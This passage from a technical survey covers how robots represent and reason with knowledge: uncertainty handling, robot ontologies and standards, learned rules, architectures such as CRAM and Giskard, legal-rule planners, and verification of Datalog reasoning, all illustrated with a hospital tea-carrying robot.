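A system can also carry uncertainty into the reasoning instead of discarding it at a threshold. One way is a probabilistic ontology, which attaches a probability to each uncertain statement. In a common version, each of these statements is true or false independently of the others, and the probability of a conclusion C is

P(C) = Σ P(W), summed over every combination W of true and false statements that entails C.

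Suppose the label "tea" is right with probability 0.9 and the temperature reading of 78 °C is right with probability 0.95. The robot has also read a "hot contents" sticker on the cup, and that reading is right with probability 0.8. The cup is a scald hazard if the label and the temperature are both right, or if the sticker reading is right, so the probability of a hazard is 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.95)(1 − 0.8), or about 0.97.

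This number is harder to explain than a refusal based on one chain, because it depends on both justifications. For the meal tray, a full explanation would cover all 1,024 justifications. The independence assumption can also fail. If steam on the lens affects both how the robot recognizes the tea and how it reads the sticker, the two errors tend to occur together, and 0.97 is too high.

Fuzzy ontologies address vagueness, which remains even when every measurement is perfect. Under the rule used so far, tea at 61 °C is hot and tea at 59 °C is not. In a fuzzy ontology, "hot" can apply to a degree that rises from 0 at 50 °C to 1 at 70 °C, so tea at 62 °C is hot to degree 0.6. The ontology's author must choose how to combine degrees. If a cup is hot to degree 0.6 and full to degree 0.7, "hot and full" has degree 0.6 if the system takes the smaller number, 0.42 if it multiplies them, and 0.3 if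 it uses a third standard formula, which adds them and subtracts 1. The facts about the cup don't determine which formula is right. Someone must also choose the degree at which the robot refuses, so its decision still depends on a threshold.

A robot can instead maintain a belief state, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be and changes with every measurement. Suppose that nine in ten drinks on the trolley are hot, and that the thermometer reports "cool" for 5% of hot drinks and 95% of cool ones. After a "cool" reading, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the drink is hot:

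(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

A robot that reasons this way has reason to keep the cup, while one that stores the reading as a fact will hand it over. But a nurse who asks why it refused needs to understand the nine-in-ten figure and both error rates. The calculation also grows quickly, since twenty drinks that may each be hot or cool give more than a million possible situations. Mota and colleagues mention a compromise from their group, in which the robot reasons logically about a coarse description of the world and uses probabilities only for the relevant part of a finer one.

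In work on robot ontologies, "belief state" often means only the statements that a robot currently accepts. *A Review and Comparison of Ontology-based Approaches to Robot Autonomy*, a 2019 survey by Olivares-Alarcos, Beßler and colleagues, describes a system called ORO that keeps a separate set of beliefs for each person or robot involved in a task. ORO could record, for example, that a nurse still believes a cup is on the table after the robot has moved it. KnowRob 2.0 also maintains a belief state, but the survey found no detailed account of how it handles contradictory information.

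### What robot ontologies contain

Besides terms for objects and places, a robot needs terms for what it can do with them. An affordance is something an object makes possible, such as pulling a drawer open by its handle. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term for what an environment offers an animal. A capability is something the robot itself can do, such as pulling, and opening the drawer requires both the affordance and the capability.

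Researchers agree on the need for such terms more than on their meanings. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues checked six ontology-based systems for sixteen basic terms, counting two versions of KnowRob as one system. Five of the six defined "object". The exception was CARESSES, a project on culturally aware care robots, in which an object is a topic that the robot can talk about. None of the six defined "behaviour" or "interaction". Even when several systems defined a term, they often meant different things by it:

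| System | What a task is | What a capability is |
|---|---|---|
| KnowRob 2.0 | a type of event, used to classify actions | a quality of the robot that can change over time |
| PMK | a kind of action | a property of the robot |
| ROSETTA | something distinct from skills, operations and physical objects | a property of a skill |
| ORO | an action in the context of robotics | not defined |

These differences affect what a reasoner can conclude. In KnowRob 2.0, a robot can lose a capability when its hardware wears out. If a capability belongs to a skill, as in ROSETTA, an engineer has to express the effect of a worn gripper in some other way.

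IEEE has tried to settle such questions with standards. Its first robot ontology standard, published in 2015 and built around CORA, came from 166 experts in 23 nations, according to NIST's *Standard Knowledge for Robots*. An extension for autonomous robots, IEEE (2021), added concepts and axioms. These include behaviour and interaction, the two terms missing from all six systems, as Gonçalves, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues explain in *IEEE Standard for Autonomous Robotics Ontology*. The standard separates a robot's function from its behaviour, so an engineer can compare what the robot is supposed to do with what it does. In the paper's example, a robot fixed to a table has to make coffee but can't reach the cup, so a mobile robot brings it. Each robot has its own description of its surroundings, and the shared terms let them tell each other where the cup is and what each will do.

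*Bridging Bots* criticizes the 2015 and 2021 standards for often lacking detail about tasks and having no connection to perception. A newer standard, IEEE (2024), defines terms for representing tasks, and a guide to using it is projected to be finished in December 2026, according to IEEE RAS's *Industry Activities*. The perception gap is harder for a standard to fill, because a committee that defines "cup" can't determine how often a particular camera recognizes one.

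In OntoBOT, the ontology presented in *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities*, each action in a task requires certain affordances, and each robot has capabilities that let it use some of them. The researchers described four robots and two activities, making breakfast and tidying the kitchen, then used database queries and a short Python program to compare what each activity required with what each robot could do. Only TIAGo could do both. HSR could tidy the kitchen but not make breakfast, because it could not pour.

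"HSR cannot pour" means that the researchers knew of no report that it could. They marked a capability as missing if they had no evidence for it, a closed-world judgement made before any reasoning began. The paper also contradicts itself about Stretch, a warehouse robot. Its description of the robots states that Stretch can hold objects but that there is no evidence that it can open or close things. Its results state that Stretch can open and close things but cannot hold them. On either account, Stretch can't complete any step of the two activities, so the verdict is the same. But the reason differs, and an engineer who relied on the wrong one might improve the wrong part of the robot.

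A reasoner can derive some of these facts from others. *Ontological Component-based Description of Robot Capabilities* (2023) infers a robot's capabilities from its components and simpler capabilities, and does the same for tools it picks up. An engineer then only has to record that the robot has a gripper and an arm. However, a wrong general rule about grippers affects every robot with a gripper.

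### Why it is hard to combine ontologies

An engineer who needs an ontology would ideally reuse an existing one, but first has to find it. *The Landscape of Ontology Reuse Approaches* (2020) describes choosing one as manual and error-prone, with popularity as almost the only available measure. Robotics still has this problem, and at a 2026 workshop researchers from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) presented the difficulties of reusing and integrating ontologies for reconfiguring robots. TUM's *We are happy to have contributed to the 2026 ICRA Joint Workshop* reports that the group is still mapping the ontologies that exist.

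Combining two ontologies can introduce errors that neither contained. Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, joined two vocabularies from British data infrastructure, IES for defence and security and HQDM for the built environment. Rovai took thirteen pairs of terms that an expert had listed as close matches, declared each pair equivalent, and ran HermiT on the result. Most software checks only whether an ontology is consistent, meaning that it has a model, and the merged ontology was. But 100 classes that had been usable in IES, including "Witness" and "Customer", could no longer have any members. The check passes because a model can leave these classes empty. Once someone records an actual witness, the knowledge base becomes inconsistent, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

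All 100 failures came from one match. HQDM's own axioms made it impossible for its class "participant" to have members, and the merger had declared this class equivalent to "event participant" in IES. Rovai's program tries weaker connections and has the reasoner test each one. It replaced the equivalence with the statement that every event participant is a "state", a broader HQDM class, and the 100 classes became usable again. The simple merger had also produced 218 entailments that neither ontology's developers had intended, and the program avoided these. The search took about two minutes on a laptop. It started from an expert's list, though, and the expert had to know that an "event" in IES lasts for some time while an "event" in HQDM is an instant, because matching by name would have joined the two.

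Robots face the same problem when one receives a plan written for another. *Automating Transfer of Robot Task Plans using Functorial Data Migrations* (2024) translates plans between a kitchen and a world of toy blocks using a map that must preserve the relations between terms. This requirement rules out nonsense, such as treating the kitchen robot's gripper as a block. It can also rule out a sensible translation if the two ontologies arrange similar knowledge differently. When the ontologies only partly overlap, some information is lost.

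### Learning rules that people can read

A robot can also learn rules from data and write them in the same form as rules that people supply. A decision tree is convenient for this because it is a series of questions about the data, and each path from the first question to an answer can be read as an if-then rule. Zaki trained one to identify types of glass from their refractive index and chemical composition. One path classifies a sample as tableware if it contains at most 0.27% barium, 2.41% magnesium and 0.03% potassium, and more than 13.75% sodium. A program, with some human help, turned such paths into rules for an ontology.

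The tree was right for 66.8% of the 214 samples and a neural network for 67.8%. This is a difference of two pieces of glass, so the tree was easier to read and almost as accurate. But both methods were wrong about a third of the time, and the tree's errors would become rules that look as authoritative as any others. The comparison also used only a small table of numbers, so it doesn't show that a tree could replace a network that recognizes cups in images.

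Mota and colleagues built learned rules into a robot's reasoning. Their system uses answer set programming, a rule language in which a conclusion can depend on the absence of evidence, as with the default for hot drinks. A program computes an answer set, a consistent set of beliefs that the rules support. To judge whether a stack of objects is stable, for example, the system first applies its rules. If they give no answer, or a wrong one on a training example, it passes the relevant part of the image to a deep neural network. The same training images go to a program that builds decision trees. A path through a tree becomes a candidate rule if at least 95% of the examples that reach its end have the same answer and at least 5% of all examples support it. The system then tests the candidate on new examples.

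The robot learns rules about actions when their outcomes differ from what it expected. Suppose it lacks the rule that it cannot pick up an object with another object on top. It tries to pick up the lower of two stacked blocks and finds that the block is not in its hand. It then simulates the action from many starting positions, records which ones produce the same mismatch, and builds a decision tree from the results. The branch for cases where the block is below something gives the missing rule. This method assumes that mechanical failures are rare, so the robot could learn false rules if its gripper often slipped.

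To test this, the researchers removed five rules about picking up and putting down objects and ran the learning program 20 times. On a strict count, 69% of the rules it learned were correct, and the program recovered 78% of the missing rules. Most of the errors were unnecessary conditions. In one learned rule, a robot no longer holds an object after putting it down, provided that it isn't holding some other object. When the researchers didn't count such conditions as errors, both figures rose to about 95%.

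The researchers then measured how the learned rules affected planning. They arranged real objects in 40 ways and chose five goals for each arrangement, which gave 200 planning problems. They did the same with simulated scenes containing more objects.

| Plans | Real scenes, without learned rules | Real scenes, with them | Simulated scenes, without learned rules | Simulated scenes, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
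| Shortest possible | 40% | 90% | 14% | 30% |
| Successful but not the best | 11% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| Failed to reach the goal | 49% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

No plan failed when the robot used the learned rules. In the simulated scenes, however, most of the plans that had failed without them were replaced by plans that worked but were longer than necessary or assumed an unnecessary exception to a default. Because the comparison was with the same robot without the learned rules, it shows that they were useful, but not that they were better than rules an engineer would have written, or that the whole system was better than a fully learned one. The objects were also few and simple, such as cubes, fruit and a toy pig.

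The way the design deletes rules would be risky in a hospital. Each rule has a strength that declines if the robot doesn't use the rule or learn it again, and the system eventually deletes weak rules. This removes rules that have stopped being useful, but it could also remove a rule against an uncommon danger, which might go unused for months. An engineer would have to exempt such rules from deletion.

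This earlier work used LeNet and AlexNet, networks designed in 1998 and 2012, but newer vision models could replace them without changing the logic. More recent projects use language models as a source of facts and rules. *Extracting Semantics* (2026) uses one to fill an ontology from the standard file that lists a robot's parts and joints, a job that had depended heavily on experts. *Taxonomy-Agnostic Neurosymbolic Grounding of Robot Kinematics* (2026) tested another program, URDF2Ontology, on such files for five robots. For a four-legged robot called Solo, the program reduced 13 parts to a body and four legs. It also turned the part name HL_KFE into "hind left lower foot", although "KFE" usually refers to bending and straightening the knee. The paper acknowledges that the program's names tend to describe the end of a limb and not the function of the part. Somebody who knows the robot still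 has to check the results, but checking them is quicker than writing them.

### Whether written knowledge is worth its cost

Some roboticists have long doubted that robots need written descriptions. Rodney Brooks argued around 1990 that the world is its own best model, so a robot should look at it again instead of consulting a stored description. A robot that did this would not rely on an hour-old fact about where a cup is. The objection today is that learning from data has overtaken written knowledge. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed its learned policy π0.5 cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, without anyone having to write an ontology of those homes. OntoBOT, from the same year, needed 421 statements to describe two activities in one kitchen, and its evaluation consisted of queries, with no robot carrying out the tasks.

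Written knowledge is also incomplete, and the gaps can make plans fail. In the experiment by Mota and colleagues, nearly half of the plans for real scenes failed without the learned rules, even though the robot only had to rearrange a few objects on a table. In response to general criticism about gaps and speed, the researchers say that answer set programming is designed for incomplete knowledge and that modern programs reason efficiently with large knowledge bases. This answers the worry about speed but only partly answers the one about gaps, because a robot can discover a missing rule about blocks by failing to lift one, but should not discover a missing rule about scalds by scalding someone.

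A more promising approach is to write rules only for what matters to safety and leave the rest to a learned policy. The work of writing rules then depends mainly on the number of dangers and much less on the number of objects in the building.

It is hard to know in advance, however, which knowledge matters to safety. The organizers of a 2026 workshop at ICRA, a leading robotics conference, give the example of a warehouse robot that has to recognize fragile items on the floor and infer what would happen if it ran over them. Fragility therefore matters to a robot that is just driving past, as well as to one that packs boxes. Even a small set of rules needs facts from learned perception, which is prone to the errors described above.

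A related proposal is to divide the work by task. Mota and colleagues apply written rules first and use a network where the rules give no answer. π0.5 divides the work differently. It first produces a short phrase for the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements. The phrase can be checked against written rules, but it comes from a network and may not match what the arm then does.

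The objection is convincing against attempts to describe a whole household by hand, but much weaker against rules that an organization already has in writing, like the standard procedures in Kambhampati's comparison. For a hospital's rule about hot drinks, the remaining task is to measure how often the robot is right when it records a drink as cool. This requires trials with real cups and thermometers, regardless of how the robot learned to carry the cups.

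## How an inference selects, changes or blocks a robot's action

A reasoner outputs statements, such as the hospital robot's "must not hand over this cup", but an arm needs a speed for each joint many times a second. An inference therefore affects the arm only if another program acts on it. Engineers use inferences to select an object or action during a task, change a plan that has failed, and block actions that would break a rule. In every case, the chain of reasoning accounts for only part of the movement, and learned models or numerical calculations produce the rest.

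### Selecting an object and a grasp during a task

A request to fetch the milk and pour it into a glass doesn't say where the milk is, which hand to use or how far to tilt the carton. CRAM, a robot control architecture from the University of Bremen, fills in such details while the task is running. *The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (Beetz, Kazhoyan and Vernon, 2023) explains that CRAM has a general plan for each verb, such as "fetch" or "pour", with placeholders, called designators, for actions, objects, locations and motions. When the robot reaches a placeholder, CRAM fills it from the plan, from a query to the knowledge base, or from the cameras. For a plate, the knowledge base could supply the facts that clean plates are usually in a cupboard and that porcelain breaks.

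CRAM expands each action into smaller ones until only simple motions remain. On the PR2, a two-armed research robot, grasping, lifting, pulling, pushing, putting, reaching and retracting all become the same motion, which moves a reference point on the gripper. At this level, pushing a cup differs from lifting it only in numbers such as the direction of movement. CRAM chooses the numbers with the highest estimated chance of success, partly by trying movements in a physics simulation. A chain of reasoning can therefore explain why the robot took a particular plate from a particular cupboard, but the gripper's exact path comes from an estimate of success.

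For years, the knowledge base behind these queries was KnowRob. The KnowRob project dates its first paper to 2009 and its second version to 2018, and a lecture at the University of Bremen (2021) lists KnowRob 2.0 as one of CRAM's five core elements. KnowRob's basic operations are ask, tell, forget and remember, according to its documentation. KnowRob stores each fact with the period during which it was true, so it can record that a cup was on the table until 10:05 and in the sink afterwards. It combines several reasoners because no single logic suits every problem. The documentation describes the OWL reasoner as incomplete, meaning it can miss some conclusions.

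Researchers were still using KnowRob in 2025. In *Generating Actionable Robot Knowledge Bases by Combining 3D Scene Graphs*, Nguyen, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) turned computer-generated homes into knowledge graphs and used KnowRob to answer questions that arise when setting a table. They assumed the robot has complete data about its surroundings, which a simulator can provide but a camera cannot. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) used KnowRob to compare plans.

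Bremen's architecture has since changed. CRAM's current documentation does not list KnowRob among its components, and the component for knowledge and reasoning is now KRROOD. *Implementing Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Object Oriented Design* (Bassiouny, Schierenbeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced KRROOD in January. With a separate ontology, engineers have to describe a cup once for the reasoner and again in the robot's software, and keep the two descriptions consistent. In KRROOD, one description in Python serves both purposes.

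A rule's condition in KRROOD can be any Python code, so it can call a geometry program to test whether a peg fits a hole. However, the rule is not guaranteed to finish running, whereas reasoning in most description logics is. KRROOD also makes the closed-world assumption, so a query for cups that are not hot also returns unmeasured cups, unless the query also requires a temperature reading.

KRROOD can acquire rules through correction. Suppose one of its rules classifies anything with a handle as a drawer. When the robot comes across a door, the program prompts an expert for a feature that distinguishes it from a drawer. The expert answers that the door is larger than one metre, and the program stores this as an exception to the rule. Bassiouny and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated robot with a shape-sorting box. A person in a virtual-reality headset demonstrated an insertion,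 and the robot tried the next one and failed. It requested another demonstration, inferred that each object has to match its hole, and inserted the remaining objects. The test was a demonstration, and they reported no success rate. KRROOD can list the rules behind a conclusion, so it can explain the choice of hole but not the arm's path to it. EASE's *High-Fidelity Digital Twin Lab*, a simulated demonstration of CRAM, shows the plan as it runs and has a console for questions about it.

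### Where symbols end and joint speeds begin

CRAM passes its motions to a controller called Giskard, which *Closing the Motion Execution Gap* (Stelter, Hassouna and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. To open a fridge, Giskard needs two constraints: the gripper stays on the handle, and the door turns on its hinge. Giskard's model of the world includes the hinge as well as the robot's joints, so an engineer can state what the door should do and let the controller work out the arm's movements.

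Giskard converts each constraint into an equation. Let b be the change that the constraint requires, such as the angle through which the hinge should turn. The controller plans a short time ahead, typically no more than a quarter of a second, and chooses joint velocities v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on such that

b = Δt (J v₀ + J v₁ + J v₂ + …) + Δt ε

Here Δt is the length of one time step, J describes how each joint's movement affects the hinge, and ε is the slack, which measures how far the movement falls short of the constraint. Many combinations of velocities and slack satisfy the equation. Giskard picks the one with the smallest weighted sum of squared velocities and squared slack. The default weights penalize leaving a constraint unmet about a hundred times more than meeting it by moving.

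The slack ensures that the controller always has a solution, even when constraints conflict, but it also lets the controller break rules that the reasoner treats as absolute. Suppose the robot must keep a cup upright and also put it on a shelf that it can reach only by tilting the cup. The controller penalizes tilting rather than forbidding it, so it may tilt the cup if that gives the smallest total penalty. Only the limits on the joints, such as their maximum speed, have no slack.

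Stelter and colleagues argue that generative AI cannot replace such a controller because it gives no formal guarantee of obeying constraints. Their own controller, Giskard, can relax the constraints that define the task, which weakens this argument. Its real advantage is that software can detect when this happens. While the robot moves, Giskard records whether each constraint is satisfied, unsatisfied or unknown, and an engineer can add monitors that pause or cancel the motion. In one example, a robot was cutting food, and a monitor paused the knife for about 0.7 seconds while a person was close. A similar monitor could stop the arm if the cup tilted by more than ten degrees, which would make the rule binding again. The researchers ran Giskard on eight types of robot with little adjustment for each.

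### Changing a plan after a failure

Inference can also help a robot whose plan has stopped working. *Ontological framework for high-level task replanning for autonomous robotic systems* (Bernardo, Sousa and Gonçalves, 2025) presents a system for a mobile robot that delivers parts in a factory. A planner produces a list of actions, and another program converts it into a behaviour tree, a branching structure of actions and conditions. The robot's software checks the tree repeatedly and chooses the next action based on what has succeeded or failed so far.

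When an action fails, the software classifies the failure using a term from the ontology, such as "object not found" or "path planning problem". Rules then recommend a recovery strategy: repeat the last action, switch to an equivalent task, drop the task, ignore the failure, or call a person. For example, the robot should call for help after a system error and try again after a network outage.

These rules can conflict. One recommends repeating the last action if a low-priority task has a tight schedule and the necessary resources are available. Another recommends an equivalent task if something blocks the path. A low-priority delivery with a blocked path can match both, so an engineer has to decide which rule takes precedence.

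The researchers tested the system on a physical robot in a laboratory at the Polytechnic Institute of Castelo Branco in Portugal, where cabinets served as two warehouses and tables as three workstations. In the first case, workstation 1 needed boxes, but the warehouse had none where the inventory listed them. The software queried the ontology for other boxes and for the minimum each workstation had to keep. Workstation 2 had 15 and had to keep 10, while workstation 3 had 10 and had to keep 5, so each could spare 5. An optimization program chose workstation 2 because it was closer to the robot. The planner then wrote a new plan, and the software replaced the old behaviour tree.

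In the second case, the researchers moved cardboard walls to block the way to a warehouse. The program that steers the robot could not find a path, and the software recorded this as a path planning problem. At the same time, an urgent order for a cylinder arrived. The new plan had the robot collect the cylinder from the other warehouse and the boxes from workstation 2.

These cases show that the whole process, from the failure to the new movement, can work on a real robot. The paper gives no number of trials or success rate, so we can't tell how often it works. It also doesn't compare the process with a simpler method, such as trying the next shelf. A person loaded the robot's platform, so the robot did no grasping.

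The ontology explains only part of the robot's route in the first case. It identified the two workstations that had boxes to spare, through queries closer to table lookups than to long chains of inference. The choice between them was based on straight-line distance, which ignores walls and could therefore favor the workstation with the longer route. A neural network had recognized the objects in the camera images, and a numerical controller steered the robot around obstacles. A complete record of why the robot went to workstation 2 would need to include the results of all these programs.

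### Penalizing routes near forbidden zones

A robot can also check its surroundings against written rules before it chooses a route. *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, by De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman, describes such a system and was presented at the RobOntics workshop on robot ontologies in December 2025. The system uses SHACL, a language for stating conditions that a knowledge graph must meet. A SHACL program checks existing facts and reports those that break a condition, whereas an OWL reasoner derives new facts from axioms.

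A neural network divides each camera image into regions such as robot, wall and restricted zone. The software turns these regions into facts, such as "the robot is near restricted zone 3", and checks them against 14 SHACL conditions. One forbids the robot from entering a restricted zone, and another limits its speed to 0.5 metres per second in a caution zone. The results go to A*, a standard algorithm for finding the path across a grid with the lowest total penalty. Squares in or near a restricted zone get a higher penalty, so A* tends to avoid them.

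The paper reports checks in under 10 milliseconds and over 95% conformance with the rules. It also reports that minimum clearance, the smallest distance to a restricted zone, was more than 15% better than when the same A* program ran without the extra costs. Both versions ran on a dataset of recorded images, and no robot drove the routes.

| | Ordinary A* | A* with safety costs |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 11.8% | 11.8% |
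| Planning time | 1,050 ms | 1,080 ms |
| Minimum clearance | 4.2 pixels | 4.8 pixels |
| Average clearance | 6.7 pixels | 7.1 pixels |

The 10 milliseconds cover one SHACL query. The system keeps this time short by rechecking only the facts that have changed since the last image. Recognizing the regions takes up to another 200 milliseconds and planning takes about a second, so the rules add little to the total. By the table's figures, minimum clearance improves by 14%, or 0.6 of a pixel. The real distance a pixel represents depends on how far away the scene is.

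The safety costs did not reduce violations. De Gasperis and colleagues say this is because they evaluated both planners on identical sets of trajectories and because SHACL does not register small changes in distance. They don't explain how a violation rate of 11.8% fits with conformance above 95%, but the two figures presumably measure different things.

The test for entering a restricted zone could also miss a robot that is well inside a large zone. It divides the area where the robot and the zone overlap by the total area they cover together, and reports a violation if the result exceeds a fixed threshold. For a robot entirely inside a zone twenty times its size, the result is only 0.05, which may fall below a threshold set high enough to ignore slight contact with a small zone. Dividing by the robot's area alone would give 1 and avoid the problem.

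The chain of reasoning in this system explains why some squares have higher costs than others. The route also depends on the neural network's regions and on how A* weighs safety against distance. Since the rules only add costs, A* can still cross a restricted zone if every other route has a higher total cost.

### Removing forbidden actions before they happen

The Legislated Planner, from Cognizant AI Lab and three universities, removes actions that it predicts will be illegal. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tested it on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The cube may enter the centre cell only after visiting a checkpoint, where a sign turns green if the cube has broken no rule on the way. The same push can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what happened earlier, which a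 fixed map of obstacles cannot express (Cognizant AI Lab, *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?*, 2026).

The rules are in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a weaker one. The rule that a green sign permits entry, for example, overrides the general ban on the centre. The logic can also state what to do after a violation. One rule has the form

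cube ⇒ obligation: (not in centre) ⊗ (leave centre)

The symbol ⊗ means that the second duty takes effect if the first is not met, so a cube that is illegally in the centre has to leave.

Before each push, the system goes through five steps:

1. The planner proposes sequences of up to three pushes.
2. A world model, which is a neural network trained to predict the effects of actions, predicts the result of each push.
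3. Probes, small models trained to interpret the world model's internal values, extract facts such as the cube's position and the colour of the sign.
4. The reasoner applies the rules to these facts, and the planner discards any push with an illegal result.
5. The planner chooses a sequence from those that remain, and the arm carries out its first push.

The researchers compared this planner with one that ignores the law and one that adds a penalty for each violation. Each completed 400 runs.

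| Treatment of an illegal push | Cube reached its goal | Cube obeyed the centre-cell rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Add a penalty | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discard the push | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The planner that discards illegal pushes obeyed all the laws in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the one that ignores the laws. Adding a penalty, which resembles the method used with SHACL, was much less effective than discarding the push, at least at the penalty size tested. But discarding pushes also made the robot fail more often. After an illegal entry, the sign turns red and the robot using this planner has to stop, so most runs that broke the law also missed the goal.

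The rules changed the robot's behaviour as intended. When entry to the centre was forbidden, the robot moved the cube there in 7.4% of the decisions where it could have, compared with 53.5% when the sign permitted it. A law added during the runs withdrew existing permissions. This left the cube illegally in the centre in 152 runs, and in 114 of them the robot followed the duty to leave and moved it out by the next step.

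About a third of the runs still broke a law, mainly because of errors in perception. When the planner was given the cube's true position from the simulator, it obeyed the laws in 93% of runs. The learned models' position estimates were off by an average of 3.1 cm. The cube is 9 cm wide and each cell about 13.3 cm, so a cube in the middle of its cell has only about 2.2 cm to spare on each side. The reasoner could therefore approve a push that put part of the cube in the forbidden cell. Errors also triggered duties that did not apply. Of 129 orders to leave the centre, 68 were issued when the cube was not in the centre.

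Treating the cube as larger than it is helped considerably. With an extra margin of 4 cm, the robot obeyed the laws in 88.7% of runs, and its success rate also rose. But a margin cannot cover every error, because 1% of predictions were off by 19 cm or more, more than the width of a cell.

The other problem is turning a legal verdict into a physical constraint. "The cube must not be in the centre cell" could refer to the cube's midpoint or to any part of it, and to its whole path or only to where it comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under each interpretation. The robot complied in 97.8% of runs if only the midpoint at rest counted, but in 65.5% if any part of the cube counted at any time. The hospital robot's rule, "must not hand over a hot cup", is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether a handover begins when the arm extends or when the fingers open.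 The researchers recommend publishing each rule with the measurement its drafters intended.

The system logs each verdict with the rule and facts behind it. By comparing the log with the simulator's record of true positions, the researchers could tell whether perception or reasoning had caused a failure. Engineers working with a physical robot would have no such record and would need independent measurements, for example from a second camera. The log can also be hard to interpret. The robot stops at a red sign because one rule then requires the cube to enter the centre, another forbids it, and a third responds to this conflict by forbidding movement. The log would report the conflict, although the rules are simply meant to stop a cube that has broken the law.

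Reaching a verdict took 16.6 milliseconds on average, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push, so the reasoning did not make the robot slow. The chain of inferences explains why the planner discarded some pushes. The push the arm made came from a partly random search among the remaining ones, guided by the world model's predictions.

### Conditions on the movement itself

Another approach is to judge a complete movement, whatever program produced it. Huerkamp, Dech and Beetz (2026), in *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion*, propose three conditions that together are enough for a movement to achieve a task:

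SatisfiesRequest ∧ Causes ∧ CanPerform ⇒ CanAchieve

"SatisfiesRequest" means that the final state is what the person asked for. "Causes" means that a physical model predicts this state from the movement. "CanPerform" means that the robot can make the movement without exceeding its joints' limits or hitting itself. If the situation is outside the range where engineers trust the physical model, the program gives no verdict. The movement could come from a learned policy instead of a planner, and the program would test it the same way.

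The researchers applied the conditions to opening and closing kitchen drawers and doors with three kinds of robot. They defined "open" as at least 90% of the joint's upper limit. Another engineer might prefer 80%, but writing the interpretation down, much as Waldner and colleagues recommend, lets a reviewer question it.

A movement can meet all three conditions and still be a bad one. "SatisfiesRequest" concerns only the final state, so a robot could open the fridge as requested and knock a glass off the counter on the way. The paper's definition of a task lets engineers list forbidden movements, but none of the three conditions refers to that list. The physical model used for the kitchen covers only how rigid parts move and leaves out forces. It therefore cannot detect excessive force, even though Huerkamp and colleagues motivate their work with a robot that pulls on a latched drawer or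 opens one hard enough to damage it. They plan to add more realistic physics. Until then, a robot that opens drawers this way also needs a force sensor and a limit on how hard it may pull.

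## What can be verified, and what each check leaves open

A hospital deciding whether to trust its tea-carrying robot can check a single decision, the set of rules, everything the control program could make the robot do, or the record of an accident. These checks need different inputs and miss different errors. They all work on written statements, so none of them proves anything about the neural networks that recognize the cups and move the arm, for which there are separate methods.

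### One decision

Fast reasoners are complicated programs, and they have bugs. Zhang, Wang and Rigger (2024), in *Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines*, tested four mature engines, including Soufflé, and found 30 bugs. Thirteen of them made an engine give a wrong result without warning. Engines save time by processing several rules together, so the researchers ran each test program normally, ran it again one rule at a time, and compared the results. In one test, node 0 of a network linked to node 1, and node 1 linked to itself. The engine CozoDB had to list every node from which two steps are possible, but it returned only node 1 and left out node 0.

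One way to guard against errors in a reasoning engine is to write a new engine and prove all of it correct, but the existing prototypes can't handle as much data as ordinary engines. In *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*, Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues instead use a small separate program to check the proofs an existing engine produces, so nobody has to trust the engine itself, however complicated it becomes.

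The checker receives the rules and a proof tree. Suppose one rule is "if x contains y, and y is a liquid, then x contains a liquid", and the engine used it to conclude that cup 1, which contains tea, contains a liquid. The checker looks for rules that have the same relations in the same order as this step, then tries to match them. This rule matches when x is cup 1 and y is tea. If the engine had concluded from the same facts that cup 2 contains a liquid, x would have to be cup 1 in the condition and cup 2 in the conclusion, so the checker would reject the step. The checker repeats this for every step down to the stored facts.

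The researchers wrote the checker in Lean and proved that it accepts a proof tree exactly when the tree is valid, and that a fact has a valid tree exactly when it is true in every model. Someone who relies on the checker still has to trust Lean, the formal definition of Datalog, and the code that reads the input files, which is much less than trusting a whole reasoning engine.

Proof trees can become very large because they repeat a shared step every time another step uses it. A proof graph stores each step once, but it can contain a loop, such as "the cup touches the saucer because the saucer touches the cup, because the cup touches the saucer". Each step in this loop applies a valid rule, yet nothing supports the conclusion. The checker therefore searches graphs for loops, unless the steps are listed so that each uses only earlier ones. Such a list cannot contain a loop, so the checker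 reads it just once.

The researchers tested the checker on proofs from Nemo, a Datalog engine, using a mid-range laptop.

| Conclusions checked | Reasoning by Nemo | Checking, as trees | Checking, as an ordered graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from a chain of 1,000 links | 59 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| 5,050, from a chain of 100 links | under 0.1 s | 2.7 s | 0.1 s |
| 1, with steps that trees repeat many times | under 0.1 s | 16 s | under 0.1 s |
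| 1,000, from the medical ontology GALEN | 7.8 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |

In the third row, the tree took up 313 megabytes and the ordered graph 12 kilobytes. The last row is the most realistic, since the rules and the ontology produced more than 1.8 million facts. Checking took less than half a millisecond per conclusion on average, so a robot could check each decision before acting on it. The times for Nemo don't include recording the steps, which a robot would also have to do.

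Even so, the checker can't yet check the whole refusal to hand over the hot cup. It supports neither numbers, which it needs to compare 78 with 60, nor negation, which the default rule needs ("unless the liquid is known to be cool"). Negation is harder to check because the proof has to show that the engine did not derive something, which can involve every fact of a certain form. Rules about unnamed things should be easier to add, since their proofs have a similar structure, and Gerlach has since built the theory of such rules in Lean. *A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean* (2026) instead brings Datalog into Lean itself, which accepts no theorem without a valid proof.

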